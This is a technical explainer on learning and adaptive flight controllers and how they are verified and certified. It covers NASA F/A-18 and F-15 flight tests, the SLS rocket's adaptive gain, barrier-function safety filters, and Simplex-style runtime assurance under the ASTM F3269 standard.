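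Schaefer and colleagues put the overall improvement at roughly 50%, based on average ratings for the coupling and stabilator failures. Miller says that the ten research flights completed in 2011 achieved improvements similar to the F-15's with a much simpler controller. The comparison is loose, since the aircraft, the tasks and most of the failures differed, but it suggests that most of the F-15's 23 weights were unnecessary for improvements of this size.

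### Where learning made handling worse

One requirement was that learning should do no harm to an undamaged aircraft. The simple and damped versions met it, but the extended version did not. One pilot rated the extended version 5 for turning quickly onto a target, complaining of "a lot more bobble in gross acquisition than I would have expected". During his quick stick movements, the pitch correction d rose and fell, changing how the nose responded as he tried to control it. He had to relax his control and let the motion die out.

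The damped version caused the most serious problem, a severe roll oscillation during formation flying with reversed roll damping. Hanson and colleagues traced it through the flight data:

1. The learned roll gain started at the right value to cancel the failure.
2. The F/A-18 got too close to the lead aircraft, and air swirling off the lead's wingtip lifted one wing more than the other. This left a steady roll error.
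3. Each time the aircraft rolled in one direction, the adaptation law multiplied that error by the roll rate and moved the gain away from its correct value.
4. The gain first fell to zero, which brought the failure back, and then went equally far in the wrong direction, which doubled the failure's effect. The oscillation started at this point.

A steady disturbance had caused parameter drift, this time within seconds instead of hours. The pilot's technique could also cause milder drift. One pilot held rudder and stick in opposite directions while tracking a target, which produced a similar steady error. Hanson and colleagues proposed filtering constant signals out of the signals used for learning in roll, as they had already done in pitch.

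Normalisation also caused problems. It slows learning when the aircraft is moving fast, so the gain changed most abruptly when the motion was close to zero. With the frozen stabilator, the pitch gain swung by more than 1 during the task, and the pilot had to work harder to compensate. The simple version, which NASA had considered too risky in the simulator, showed no significant side effects in flight.

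These problems were hard to see in accumulated tracking error, the usual performance measure. With weak pitch damping, the damped version reduced one pilot's tracking error to about the level of the undamaged aircraft, but he rated the handling 5, compared with 2 for the undamaged aircraft. A stability proof that bounds the tracking error would not have revealed the difference either.

### L1 control on a model airliner and a Learjet

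In the same period, NASA tested L1 adaptive control on AirSTAR, an uncrewed research aircraft built at 5.5% of an airliner's size. *L1 Adaptive Control Law in support of Large Flight Envelope Modeling Work* gives its wingspan as 6.5 feet and its take-off weight as 54 pounds. NASA matched its weight to its size so that results would carry over to a full-size aircraft. Its motions happen about 4.3 times faster than a full-size aircraft's, so the controller has less time to react.

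*March ’10 Deployment*, by the University of Illinois group that developed L1 control, describes a flight on 24 March 2010. The controller flew the aircraft for about 14 minutes while engineers reduced the aircraft's stability in pitch and in roll and yaw together, until it no longer tended to return to level flight on its own. They also locked two segments of the left elevator. The pilot on the ground could still fly the planned pattern. NASA later tested the aircraft in and beyond the stall, where the airflow separates from the wing and models are least reliable. NASA used L1 control again in September 2010 to help model a wide range of flight conditions.

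The first L1 tests with a pilot on board followed, using a Learjet that the company Calspan had modified to imitate other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School ran them, according to the University of Illinois' *Applications in Flight Control*. After two days of flying above 10,000 feet, the team judged the controller safe at low altitude and used it for eight touch-and-go landings, some with simulated failures.

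These flights covered more dangerous conditions than the F/A-18 tests. But they are weaker evidence that learning helps, because an L1 controller behaves almost like a fixed one. The L1 controller could fly a damaged aircraft, but a fixed controller with the same filter might have done so too.

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project took learning further. It aimed to replace much of the modelling on the ground by having the aircraft estimate its own aerodynamics in flight and calculate its control laws from them. The thesis *L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly* describes flight tests in which an L1 controller handled the large uncertainty at the start. L1 theory first had to be extended because the reference model also changed in flight.

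### The X-36 and guided bombs

Boeing had flown a learning neural network on an uncrewed aircraft before NASA's F-15 programme began. The X-36 was a remotely piloted, 28%-scale model of a tailless fighter. In December 1998 it made two flights with software from the Air Force Research Laboratory in which a neural network compensated for failed flaps, ailerons or rudders. NASA says the flights proved the approach viable, but two flights are too few to show how reliable it was.

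Boeing then used adaptive control in the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. Kevin Wise and Eugene Lavretsky of Boeing describe this work in IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition* (2019). The first version was for a 500-pound bomb, whose aerodynamics and weight distribution vary enough to reduce accuracy. A laser-guided version later went into production. Its fixed controller normally flies the bomb alone, and the adaptive part engages only if the bomb starts to deviate from its expected behaviour.

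The main benefit for the laser-guided version was lower cost. The new sensor on the nose changed the airflow, but adaptation covered the uncertainty, so Boeing could develop and test the bomb without expensive wind-tunnel work. This is easier than saving a damaged aircraft because engineers know roughly what will vary and by how much. The bomb was a military weapon, so it did not need approval from a civil regulator. Wise and Lavretsky do not describe how the military approved it.

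Boeing also used robust adaptive control on Phantom Eye, a high-altitude drone. Wise received an award for this work, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Kevin Wise*.

### One adaptive gain on a Moon rocket

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis missions to the Moon, has the best-documented adaptive controller in service. A conventional gain-scheduled controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part multiplies its commands by a number k, which is normally 1. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give a formula that amounts to:

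k = 1 + (a term that grows with tracking error) − (a term that grows with vibration)

The computer limits and smooths this value. If the rocket responds too sluggishly, k rises. If the steering commands contain the rapid oscillations typical of a bending structure or sloshing fuel, k falls. When neither is happening, k returns to 1, so the controller doesn't keep any adjustment for long.

The X-15's adaptive controller partly inspired the vibration term, but the rocket's controller starts from a gain that engineers have already checked instead of searching for the highest usable one. An early version could only vary the gain between 0.5 and 2, which matched a NASA guideline that the rocket should stay stable if its gain halves or doubles.

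Because only one number changes on each axis, and only within fixed limits, engineers could apply several established methods to it. From 2014 to 2016 NASA's engineering safety centre and the SLS team:

- held k at each of its limits and calculated ordinary stability margins
- used the circle criterion, a classical test, to check whether any variation of k within the limits could make the rocket unstable
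- proved stability with a Lyapunov function for a modified version of the controller, without the vibration term
- analysed the vibration term with describing functions, because they knew of no stability proof for it
- simulated extreme cases that they had designed to break the controller.

In simulation, adaptation increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, or a factor of about 1.8.

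NASA had also tested the software on the F/A-18 in 2013, flying 95 imitation launches with the aircraft made to respond like the much slower rocket. Miller reports that the adaptive gain performed as intended in most of them, but interacted badly with manual steering. When a pilot moved the stick sharply to get a stronger response, the controller treated the movement as vibration and reduced the gain. The team also found several software bugs by investigating anomalies in the flights that seemed insignificant.

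The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, without a crew. The gain stayed within 10% of 1 for most of the ascent. It moved further only in yaw, as the boosters burned out, and stayed within the range simulations had predicted. The flight showed the adaptive controller did no harm in normal conditions, but did not test whether it could save a rocket in trouble. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration* (2026) reports that an SLS launched four astronauts on 1 April 2026. NASA designed the adaptive part to be switched off if needed, so the launch alone does not prove it was active.

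NASA reviewed and accepted this controller for its own rocket. Civil aviation still had no certified equivalent, as Nguyen (2018) noted in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*.

### What simplicity costs

Nguyen, who developed optimal control modification, recommends using as few adaptive parameters as possible. The flights support this advice for analysis. With one bounded gain per axis, the SLS engineers could check both the gain's range and how it moved within that range. Hanson and colleagues could trace an oscillation on the F/A-18 to a particular gain at a particular second because the controller learned only two numbers. But they found the oscillation only by flying, so having few parameters did not make the F/A-18's behaviour predictable.

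Simplicity also limits which failures a controller can correct. The simple version of the F/A-18's controller could not cancel coupling between roll and pitch, and the rocket's gain can strengthen or weaken a command but cannot redirect it. The easiest designs to approve are therefore the least able to handle unforeseen damage, which was the original reason for adaptive control.

Whether learning is worth adding to a good fixed controller depends on how much uncertainty remains. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (2021) asks whether designers could just make the fixed controller more robust. For the frozen stabilator on the F/A-18, that would mostly have been enough. For the guided bomb, adaptation was worthwhile because it cost less than the wind-tunnel tests that would have reduced the uncertainty. For the rocket, VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge that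 engineers can tune a fixed controller well enough for all the variations they expect, but justify adaptation by the variations they don't expect. They cite a Conestoga rocket lost in 1995 because its designers had the wrong frequency for a bending vibration, and the control system ran out of hydraulic fluid while reacting to it.

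## How can a network be verified when its weights change in flight?

NASA's engineers cleared the F-15 to fly with a learning network mainly by limiting what the network could do to the aircraft, because they could not know in advance which weights it would learn. Researchers also built tools that evaluate a network while it runs, and tools that search simulations for its worst behaviour. More recent methods pass a learning controller's commands through a safety filter. The filter can work with any weights, but its guarantee depends on how well engineers can bound the errors in their model of the machine.

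### Clearing the F-15 for flight

Theorists had published a stability proof for this type of controller, but *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the project team's own attempt with Lyapunov methods was "not conclusive". The engineers therefore assumed that the network might send any command at any time, and set out to show that the aircraft would survive the worst one.

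Separate computers made this approach possible. The conventional controller ran on four redundant flight computers, which Burken and Larson label Level A. The network ran on a single research processor, which they label Level B, and could affect the aircraft only by sending corrections for roll, pitch and yaw. The safety monitors ran 80 times a second on the flight computers, so they did not depend on the research processor.

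The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which a faulty command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. Larson and colleagues report two limits on the harm. The pilots would accept a disturbance of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways when the network disconnected. The structural load also had to stay within 80% of its design limit, which left room for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the learning.

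The team drew the controller as a block diagram, and a program translated the diagram into C code. To check the translation, engineers fed the same inputs to the diagram, the C code on an ordinary computer, and the C code on the flight processor, then compared the outputs. They accepted small differences because the aircraft's data bus rounds 64-bit numbers to 16 bits.

Each software requirement then had its own scripted test, which a test conductor and a witness marked pass or fail. The tests covered equipment faults, the jolt when the network disconnected, and the network's operation with and without simulated failures. Engineers corrected some problems by editing a settings file, which included the upper and lower limits on the weights. They judged other problems minor and flew without fixing them.

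These tests checked the code for the learning rule but not the weights it would produce in flight, so the engineers relied on limiters to handle those weights.

### Limiting the network's commands

One monitor disconnected the network whenever the aircraft left a permitted range of flight conditions. The wider of the monitor's two ranges allowed angles of attack from −4 to 12 degrees, vertical accelerations from −2 to 5 g, and altitudes from 15,000 to 35,000 feet.

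In simulation, this monitor reacted too late. When engineers inserted a nose-up hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never tripped at all. The team therefore added a floating limiter, which watches the network's command instead of the aircraft's response:

1. The limiter places a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators can follow.
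2. The window drifts towards the command, but slowly.
3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it to the window's drift rate, tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
4. If the command stays at the edge for too long (0.1 seconds in pitch, 0.25 in roll and yaw), the flight computers fade back to conventional control over one second.

A command outside a fixed outer range also disconnects the network. The commands are angular accelerations, and the pitch window was set to 52 degrees per second squared. Suppose this is the distance from the window's centre to its edge, and a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 200. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the limiter would let through 52 immediately and about 9 more over the next tenth of a second, then disconnect the network.

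To test the limiter, engineers simulated demanding manoeuvres and inserted a hardover at every half-second, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not fly any condition that exceeded the 80% load limit, unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs brought the load down. These are the results for hardovers in level flight:

| Simulated failure | Peak vertical acceleration, limiter off | Peak vertical acceleration, limiter on | Peak fuselage load, limiter off | Peak fuselage load, limiter on |
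|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% of design limit | Well below 80% |
| Left stabilator frozen at trim | 8.5 g | 2.5 g | Over 150% of design limit | Well below 80% |

As a further safeguard, a loads monitor estimated the stress at 40 points on the aircraft and disconnected the network if the estimate at any point exceeded that point's design limit.

A limiter is hard to design because a damaged aircraft may need a large, fast correction, which looks much like a fault. To allow for this, NASA kept the window almost still before the failure, let it drift faster for three seconds afterwards, and then switched to a final setting. The drift rates also depended on which surface had failed and by how much. Engineers could do this because they were simulating the failures and knew exactly when each would begin. In a real emergency, the aircraft would first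 have to detect and identify the damage.

Even with these settings, the limiter sometimes disconnected the network within a few computing steps after it was switched on, mostly in simulations of the largest failures. Burken and Larson count 14 disconnections by the floating limiter during the project. Pilots also had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could drift.

The evidence for the limiter is strong because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. But it shows only that a faulty network was unlikely to overload the aircraft, and leaves open whether a working one would help the pilot. A slow oscillation between pilot and network, like the one in the 2006 flights, could stay within such limits.

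### Measuring confidence in the network

Researchers at NASA's Ames centre built a tool to estimate how well the network was performing at each moment. The tool calculates a band around the network's output that should contain the correct value with 95% probability, so a wide band means low confidence (Gupta and Schumann, *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*).

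The tool uses Bayesian statistics, which treat each weight as a range of possible values and narrow the range as data arrive. For a network whose output is a weighted sum, the standard calculation is

variance of the output = βᵀSβ + s²

Here β is the list of inputs, S describes the remaining uncertainty in the weights, and s² is the variance of the noise. A standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the 95% band extends about two standard deviations on either side of the output.

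Suppose a network has two weights, each with a starting variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. After 100 measurements in which both inputs equal 1, the sum of the weights is known accurately, but the measurements give no information about their difference. The band is about ±0.2 if both inputs are 1 again, but widens to ±2.8 if one changes to −1. The tool can therefore warn that the aircraft has entered a situation the data do not cover, before any tracking error appears.

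Gupta and Schumann tried the tool on three simulated F-15 flights. The band was narrow for the undamaged aircraft and much wider when a control surface was stuck. In the case closest to the stability limit, the network's output oscillated widely and confidence was very low. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure. The band widened sharply after the failure, then narrowed as further pilot commands gave the network more to learn from. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) shows high confidence alongside small control errors after a 2-degree stabilator failure.

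The measure moved in the right direction in a few cases, but neither of Gupta's papers gives a confidence level at which the network should be disconnected, or a false-alarm rate for the tool. The tool also measures the accuracy of the network's output, not the stability of the aircraft. In the earlier example of parameter drift, the measured error shrinks for two hours while the gain rises towards instability. A tool that assesses the network by how well it fits the data could show rising confidence throughout.

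### Monitoring convergence and stability

Another approach is to check whether the weights have settled. This is limited evidence that the network has learned well, because learning can stop at poor weights. Jacklin and colleagues describe a search that reduces the error step by step until any small change would increase it. The search stops there, even if a very different set of weights would be much better. The stopping point depends on the starting weights, which matters because an aircraft may have to restart its controller in mid-flight.

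Weights can also settle correctly and then deteriorate. Once an indirect controller works well, its commands hardly change, so the learning algorithm loses the varied input it needs (persistent excitation). Sensor noise then dominates the measurements, and the algorithm may wrongly estimate that the controls have almost no effect. Jacklin and colleagues warn that the usual remedies, adding excitation or pausing the learning, are very difficult to verify.

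Other researchers monitored stability more directly by calculating an energy-like quantity during flight, similar to a Lyapunov function, and raising an alarm if it grew. Another monitor learned the region where normal data fell and flagged anything outside it. Some researchers combined the outputs of several monitors into a single confidence score. A warning from any of these monitors is useful only if there is time to act on it and something safer to switch to.

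### Searching for the worst case in simulation

Simulation can reveal bad combinations of weights, damage and pilot inputs before flight, but random testing is too slow for aviation's safety targets. Belcastro notes in *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions* that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by random simulation alone would take about three billion runs without a failure, in a simulator that represents the real conditions correctly.

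Engineers therefore use tools to direct the search. Jacklin and colleagues describe one called RASCLE, which changes the uncertain quantities in whatever direction reduces stability fastest. It can find an unstable case in relatively few runs but may miss a worse one elsewhere. Belcastro describes a tool that uses a simplified analysis to choose suspicious conditions, tests them in a detailed simulation and revises the test plan as results arrive.

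In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) tested a 2001 research model of the F-15 controller by varying 11 of its settings, with five ranges for each. Testing every combination would have taken almost 49 million runs, so they chose 487 runs that included every combination of ranges for any three settings.

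Slightly over half of the runs failed because the software produced "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. Fewer than 10% of runs succeeded when one roll gain was above 0.54, but failures were also common at lower values. The failures disappeared when the researchers removed the neural networks, which suggested that the fault was in the roll network.

They then used a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states that software can reach. It ran out of memory on the whole simulation, so they gave it only the roll network and the inputs from a failed run. It traced the fault to a number that the code passed to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting that number removed the failures. Thompson and colleagues point out that such a fault could have been fatal on an aircraft. The fault was an ordinary programming error, which engineers can fix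 permanently, but the learning made it harder to find.

*Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, by He, Lee and Davies, tries to predict the results of tests that nobody has run. It fits a statistical model to a sample of F-15 simulations. The model reproduces the known results and predicts the others with a margin of error. It assumes that similar inputs usually give similar results, and where behaviour changes abruptly, it divides the inputs into separate regions. But if failures are scattered among successes, as in Thompson's example, a sample may give little warning of the next failure.

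Formal verification can cover every case within stated limits. Tiwari verified a direct adaptive flight controller by writing its assumptions and guarantees as templates with unknown numbers, then using a program to find numbers that made the guarantees true. The bounded-error proofs have the same form: they assume a limit on the network's approximation error and guarantee a limit on the tracking error. The result is proven for the equations, but it applies to the aircraft only if the damage stays within the assumed limits.

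### Filtering commands with a barrier function

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a rule about what the controller may command now. Engineers first choose a function h that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a plant x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, the command u must then satisfy

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h is changing. In the second, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and α(h) is often a constant times h. The inequality lets the plant approach the limit, but more slowly the closer it gets. At the limit, h cannot fall.

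Take the earlier plant, x′ = x + u, and suppose that x must never exceed 1. A suitable function is h = 1 − x. With α(h) = h, the inequality becomes

u ≤ 1 − 2x

At x = 0.5, the highest safe command is 0. If a learning controller outputs −0.3, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the controller outputs 0.8, the filter substitutes 0, the closest command that satisfies the inequality. The controller's weights do not appear in the calculation, so the guarantee holds for any weights, including ones that change at every step.

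It does require an actuator that is strong enough. At x = 1, the filter needs a command of −1 or lower, and if the actuator can only reach −0.8, the plant will cross the limit. The filter also needs an accurate model. Suppose an unknown disturbance d, such as wind, pushes the plant so that x′ = x + u + d. If a network estimates the disturbance as d̂ with an error of at most D, the filter must allow for the worst case:

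u ≤ 1 − 2x − d̂ − D

Before learning, the engineers might assume d̂ = 0 and D = 1, so at x = 0.5 the highest permitted command is −1. If the network's estimate then becomes d̂ = 0.5, with an error of at most D = 0.1, the limit rises to −0.6. Learning makes the filter less cautious, and the guarantee stays absolute as long as D is an upper bound on the error. The engineers still need a way to find D while the network is learning.

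### Adaptive barriers on a small drone

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) estimates D from recent prediction errors using conformal prediction. The method collects errors on data the current network has not trained on, then sets D so that, for example, 90% of those errors fall below it. If future errors resemble recent ones, the next error will also be below D with 90% probability. A sudden gust can break that assumption, and giving recent errors more weight only partly fixes this.

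Their 2025 version also learned in flight but had no proven bound on the learning error, and they say delays in training led to safety violations. The new guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the disturbance, the network's estimate and the vehicle's path change no faster than known rates.

There are two ways to calculate D, one with a proof and one approximate. The method with a proof produces a very cautious controller. In one simulation, it kept the vehicle an average of 1.10 metres from an obstacle, compared with 0.16 metres for the approximate method. The approximate method estimates the disturbance from differences between successive measurements, so its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

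The hardware tests used the approximate method, with a confidence level of 90%. A 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure-of-eight in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, and had to stay at least one metre from the centres of two obstacles. The table gives averages over five flights:

| Controller | Time spent too close | Average distance outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case barrier without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
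| Two older adaptive barriers | About 53% | 0.06 m |
| New barrier, starting after about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| New barrier, starting after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| New barrier, trained beforehand on one flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| New barrier, trained beforehand on two flights | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The new barrier was far safer than the older adaptive ones, but it violated the limit more often than the barrier without a learned model. It did allow flight closer to the obstacles. The largest violations occurred in the flights that started learning after about 4 seconds, and correspond to roughly 12 centimetres inside the limit.

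A confidence level of 90% is also far below what aviation requires. It applies to the model's error at a given moment, not to a whole flight, so at 100 control steps a second the bound could be wrong about ten times a second. Most of these errors do no harm, because the vehicle is usually far from the limit or the disturbance is pushing it away. But the guarantee does not rule out a run of errors when the vehicle is near the limit and the disturbance is pushing it closer.

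### Checking a neural certificate during operation

A barrier function for a complicated machine is difficult to find by hand, so researchers also train neural networks to act as barrier functions. Such a network, called a neural certificate, proves nothing until someone has checked that it satisfies the inequality throughout the safe region. Testing a grid of points soon becomes impractical, as it does for learned weights, because each added dimension multiplies the number of points.

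Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the part of the region that the machine could reach soon. At each step, their monitor:

1. measures the current state
2. uses a model and known limits on the commands to calculate a region containing every state the machine could reach within a set time
3. checks the certificate in the parts of that region that matter for safety
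4. triggers a fail-safe response if the check fails.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. One certificate was a network with 8 layers of 16 neurons, and an attempt to check it in advance had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between the controller's commands.

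The monitor caught faults more often when it looked further ahead. For a certificate already known to be wrong, it raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. In the remaining runs, the satellite had not come close enough to the faulty part of the certificate for the fault to matter within that time.

This guarantee is absolute, but only for the time the monitor looks ahead, and only if the model and command limits are correct and each check finishes on time. Henzinger and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with a certificate that did not change. The monitor needs no access to the controller's weights, so it could in principle supervise a controller that learns, provided the controller's commands stay within the assumed limits. It would not account for damage that changes how the aircraft responds unless the model allowed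 for that damage. If the aircraft is close to the edge of the safe region when the alarm comes, the fail-safe response may be too late.

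## Can a monitor and a backup controller replace proof?

A monitor and a backup controller can remove the need to prove anything about how a learning controller works, but engineers still have to prove that the monitor reacts in time and that the backup can recover the aircraft from wherever it takes over. This approach is called runtime assurance, and one military version has saved at least 12 fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Runtime assurance suits adaptive controllers less well, because the damage they are meant to handle may also make the backup fail.

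### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to install new control software while the plant is running, and demonstrated it on a process used to make semiconductors. It has four parts:

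- The untrusted controller is normally in charge. It can be complicated, unverified or still learning.
- The trusted controller is simpler, and engineers verify it in the conventional way.
- The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still recover the plant from its present state.
- The switch connects one of the two controllers to the actuators.

Lui Sha, one of the inventors, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with a sorting program whose engineers have verified a slow method but not a fast one. They can let the fast method rearrange a list, check that the result is in order, and run the slow method if the result is out of order or the fast method takes too long. The output is then always correct, even if the fast method is faulty. For a list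 of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow method (bubble sort) can take about 500,000.

Control is harder because nobody can check directly whether an elevator command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks the command's consequences, and rejects only commands that might take the plant to a state the trusted controller could not handle. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has new and sophisticated normal control software and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The example shows the design in use on an airliner, but the 777's normal controller does not learn.

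The only fact about the untrusted controller that this argument uses is what its commands could do to the plant before the next check, and the actuator limits determine that. Because the argument doesn't use the controller's weights or update rule, it holds however the weights change, as a barrier-function argument does.

### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the plant safe. Take the example plant again, x′ = x + u, with an actuator that limits u to between −1 and 1. If x is positive, the strongest possible correction is u = −1, which gives

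x′ = x − 1

Full correction reduces |x| only while it is below 1. Above 1, |x| keeps growing even with full correction, so recovery is impossible.

The monitor has to switch earlier than that, because it looks at the plant only at intervals. In the worst case, the untrusted controller commands u = 1 just after a check and holds it until the next one, T seconds later. Starting from x₀, the plant then reaches

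x = (x₀ + 1)eᵀ − 1

This stays below 1 only if x₀ is less than 2e⁻ᵀ − 1, which is therefore the point at which the monitor must switch.

| Time between checks | Switch at \|x\| = | Share of the recoverable region left for the untrusted controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.98 | 98% |
| 0.1 s | 0.81 | 81% |
| 0.2 s | 0.64 | 64% |
| 0.5 s | 0.21 | 21% |
| 0.69 s | 0 | None |

Slower monitoring is still safe if the engineers lower the threshold to match, but the untrusted controller then has a smaller range to work in. With checks more than 0.69 seconds apart, it could not safely run at all. Other imperfections also require a lower threshold. If the switch itself takes another tenth of a second, the threshold drops from 0.81 to 0.64, as if the checks were twice as far apart. A disturbance that can push the plant by up to 0.2 in either direction shrinks the recoverable region to 0.8 and the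 threshold to 0.61.

An aircraft has too many state variables for engineers to calculate the region from one equation. A common method is to find a Lyapunov function V for the trusted controller, then look for a level below which V always falls and the commands stay within the actuator limits. The resulting region is safe but can be much too small. In the example, with V = x² and the trusted controller u = −3x, the method certifies only |x| up to 0.33, where the command reaches its limit. With its commands capped at that limit, the same controller recovers from any |x| below 1. With a gentler controller, u = −1.25x, the method certifies |x| up to 0.8, but this controller takes 2.8 seconds to halve a deviation instead of 0.35.

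Engineers can also use barrier functions to mark the boundary, or have the computer predict the recovery manoeuvre in flight and check that it would succeed.

### Checking the argument by machine

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the Simplex argument in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their work at NASA covers any untrusted controller, because they left its equations unspecified. The system stays safe if three conditions hold:

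1. The plant starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition or a handover condition holds.
2. While the untrusted controller runs under monitoring, the plant stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the trusted controller keeps the plant safe for as long as it runs.

In the example, the monitor's condition is |x| < 0.81 and the handover condition is |x| < 1. The second step holds because no command between −1 and 1 can take x from 0.81 to beyond 1 in a tenth of a second. If the trusted controller is to hand control back later, a fourth condition is that it does so only when the monitor's condition holds again.

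Slagel and colleagues then applied the rule to three cases with uncrewed aircraft. In one, a drone follows another and must not get too close. The proof needed the extra assumption that the time between checks is no longer than the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. With speeds between 5 and 15 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 5 seconds. They report discovering this requirement while doing the proof.

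However, the switching distance printed in the paper appears to be wrong. With those speeds and one second between checks, the formula makes the follower brake when the gap is 24 metres more than the minimum separation. But the follower could close 10 metres before the next check and another 25 while braking, so it needs 35. This may be only a misprint, but it illustrates a general weakness of formal proof. A proof covers the formulas that engineers gave the prover, which may not be the ones they build into the aircraft.

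In another case, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular area. The untrusted controller flies the aircraft in an inner circle, and when the aircraft leaves that circle, the trusted controller turns it back towards the centre. The ring between the inner circle and the outer limit must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the turning radius. For an aircraft with a speed of 20 metres per second and a turning radius of 100 metres, one check per second requires a ring 220 metres wide.

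### What the standards ask for

The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for runtime assurance in 2017, F3269, and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing before flight that a function is safe. ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, though parts may apply to crewed ones. It divides the system as follows:

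| ASTM's name | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work, without assurance | The untrusted controller |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Confirms that the measurement of x is plausible |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses which output to use | Compares \|x\| with 0.81 every 0.1 s |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Sends one controller's u to the actuator |
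| Recovery function | Keeps the plant safe | u = −3x, limited to ±1 |

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) also distinguishes the predefined bounds of acceptable behaviour from the monitor's trigger threshold, which lies inside them. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. In the example, the bound is 1 and the threshold is 0.81.

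In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard of that name, explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function still need the design assurance level that the complex function's task would demand. If a failure in that task could be catastrophic, all three need level A. Runtime assurance saves effort by exempting the complex function from that requirement.

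Coverage is the part of the intended operation where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Designers must fill any gap with another monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation there. For instance, if a recovery manoeuvre needs 300 metres of height, the untrusted controller cannot fly below 300 metres unless the designers provide a different manoeuvre for low altitude.

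The 2021 edition also lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the approval. This is relevant to adaptive control because a controller that rewrites its own weights is, in effect, upgraded very often. One of the standard's appendices covers a neural adaptive controller on an uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues say that an experimental aircraft has flown with such a controller over two decades, with a human safety pilot as the recovery function. People are versatile backups but slow. In the example plant, a pilot who took half a second to notice and react would leave the untrusted controller only a fifth of the range.

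NASA's guidance is stricter about the untrusted function. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that developers still meet all their assurance obligations for it, even with a monitor and backup in place. They reason that safety has to hold for the combined system, whose parts may interact unexpectedly, and that a well-assured function gives a second layer of defence. They consider this consistent with ASTM's warning against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design.

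NASA's position is safer, but it weakens the main reason to use runtime assurance for adaptive control, since engineers who could meet the usual obligations for a controller that learns in flight would have much less need for it. A reasonable compromise is to claim credit for what they can verify, such as the code of the update rule, and rely on the monitor for the learned weights. Nagarajan and colleagues mention earlier research on autopilots that gave this kind of partial credit.

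### A framework for adaptive flight control

The Air Force Research Laboratory funded a three-year project to extend Simplex to complex autonomous aircraft. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* (Schierman, DeVore and Richards, 2014) describes two main changes. The first was to allow several backup controllers, including some used only for the transition, so the system could recover across the aircraft's full range of flight conditions. The second was to put a monitor at each level of control, because untrusted software might be used to stabilise the aircraft, steer it along a path, manage the flight or plan the mission.

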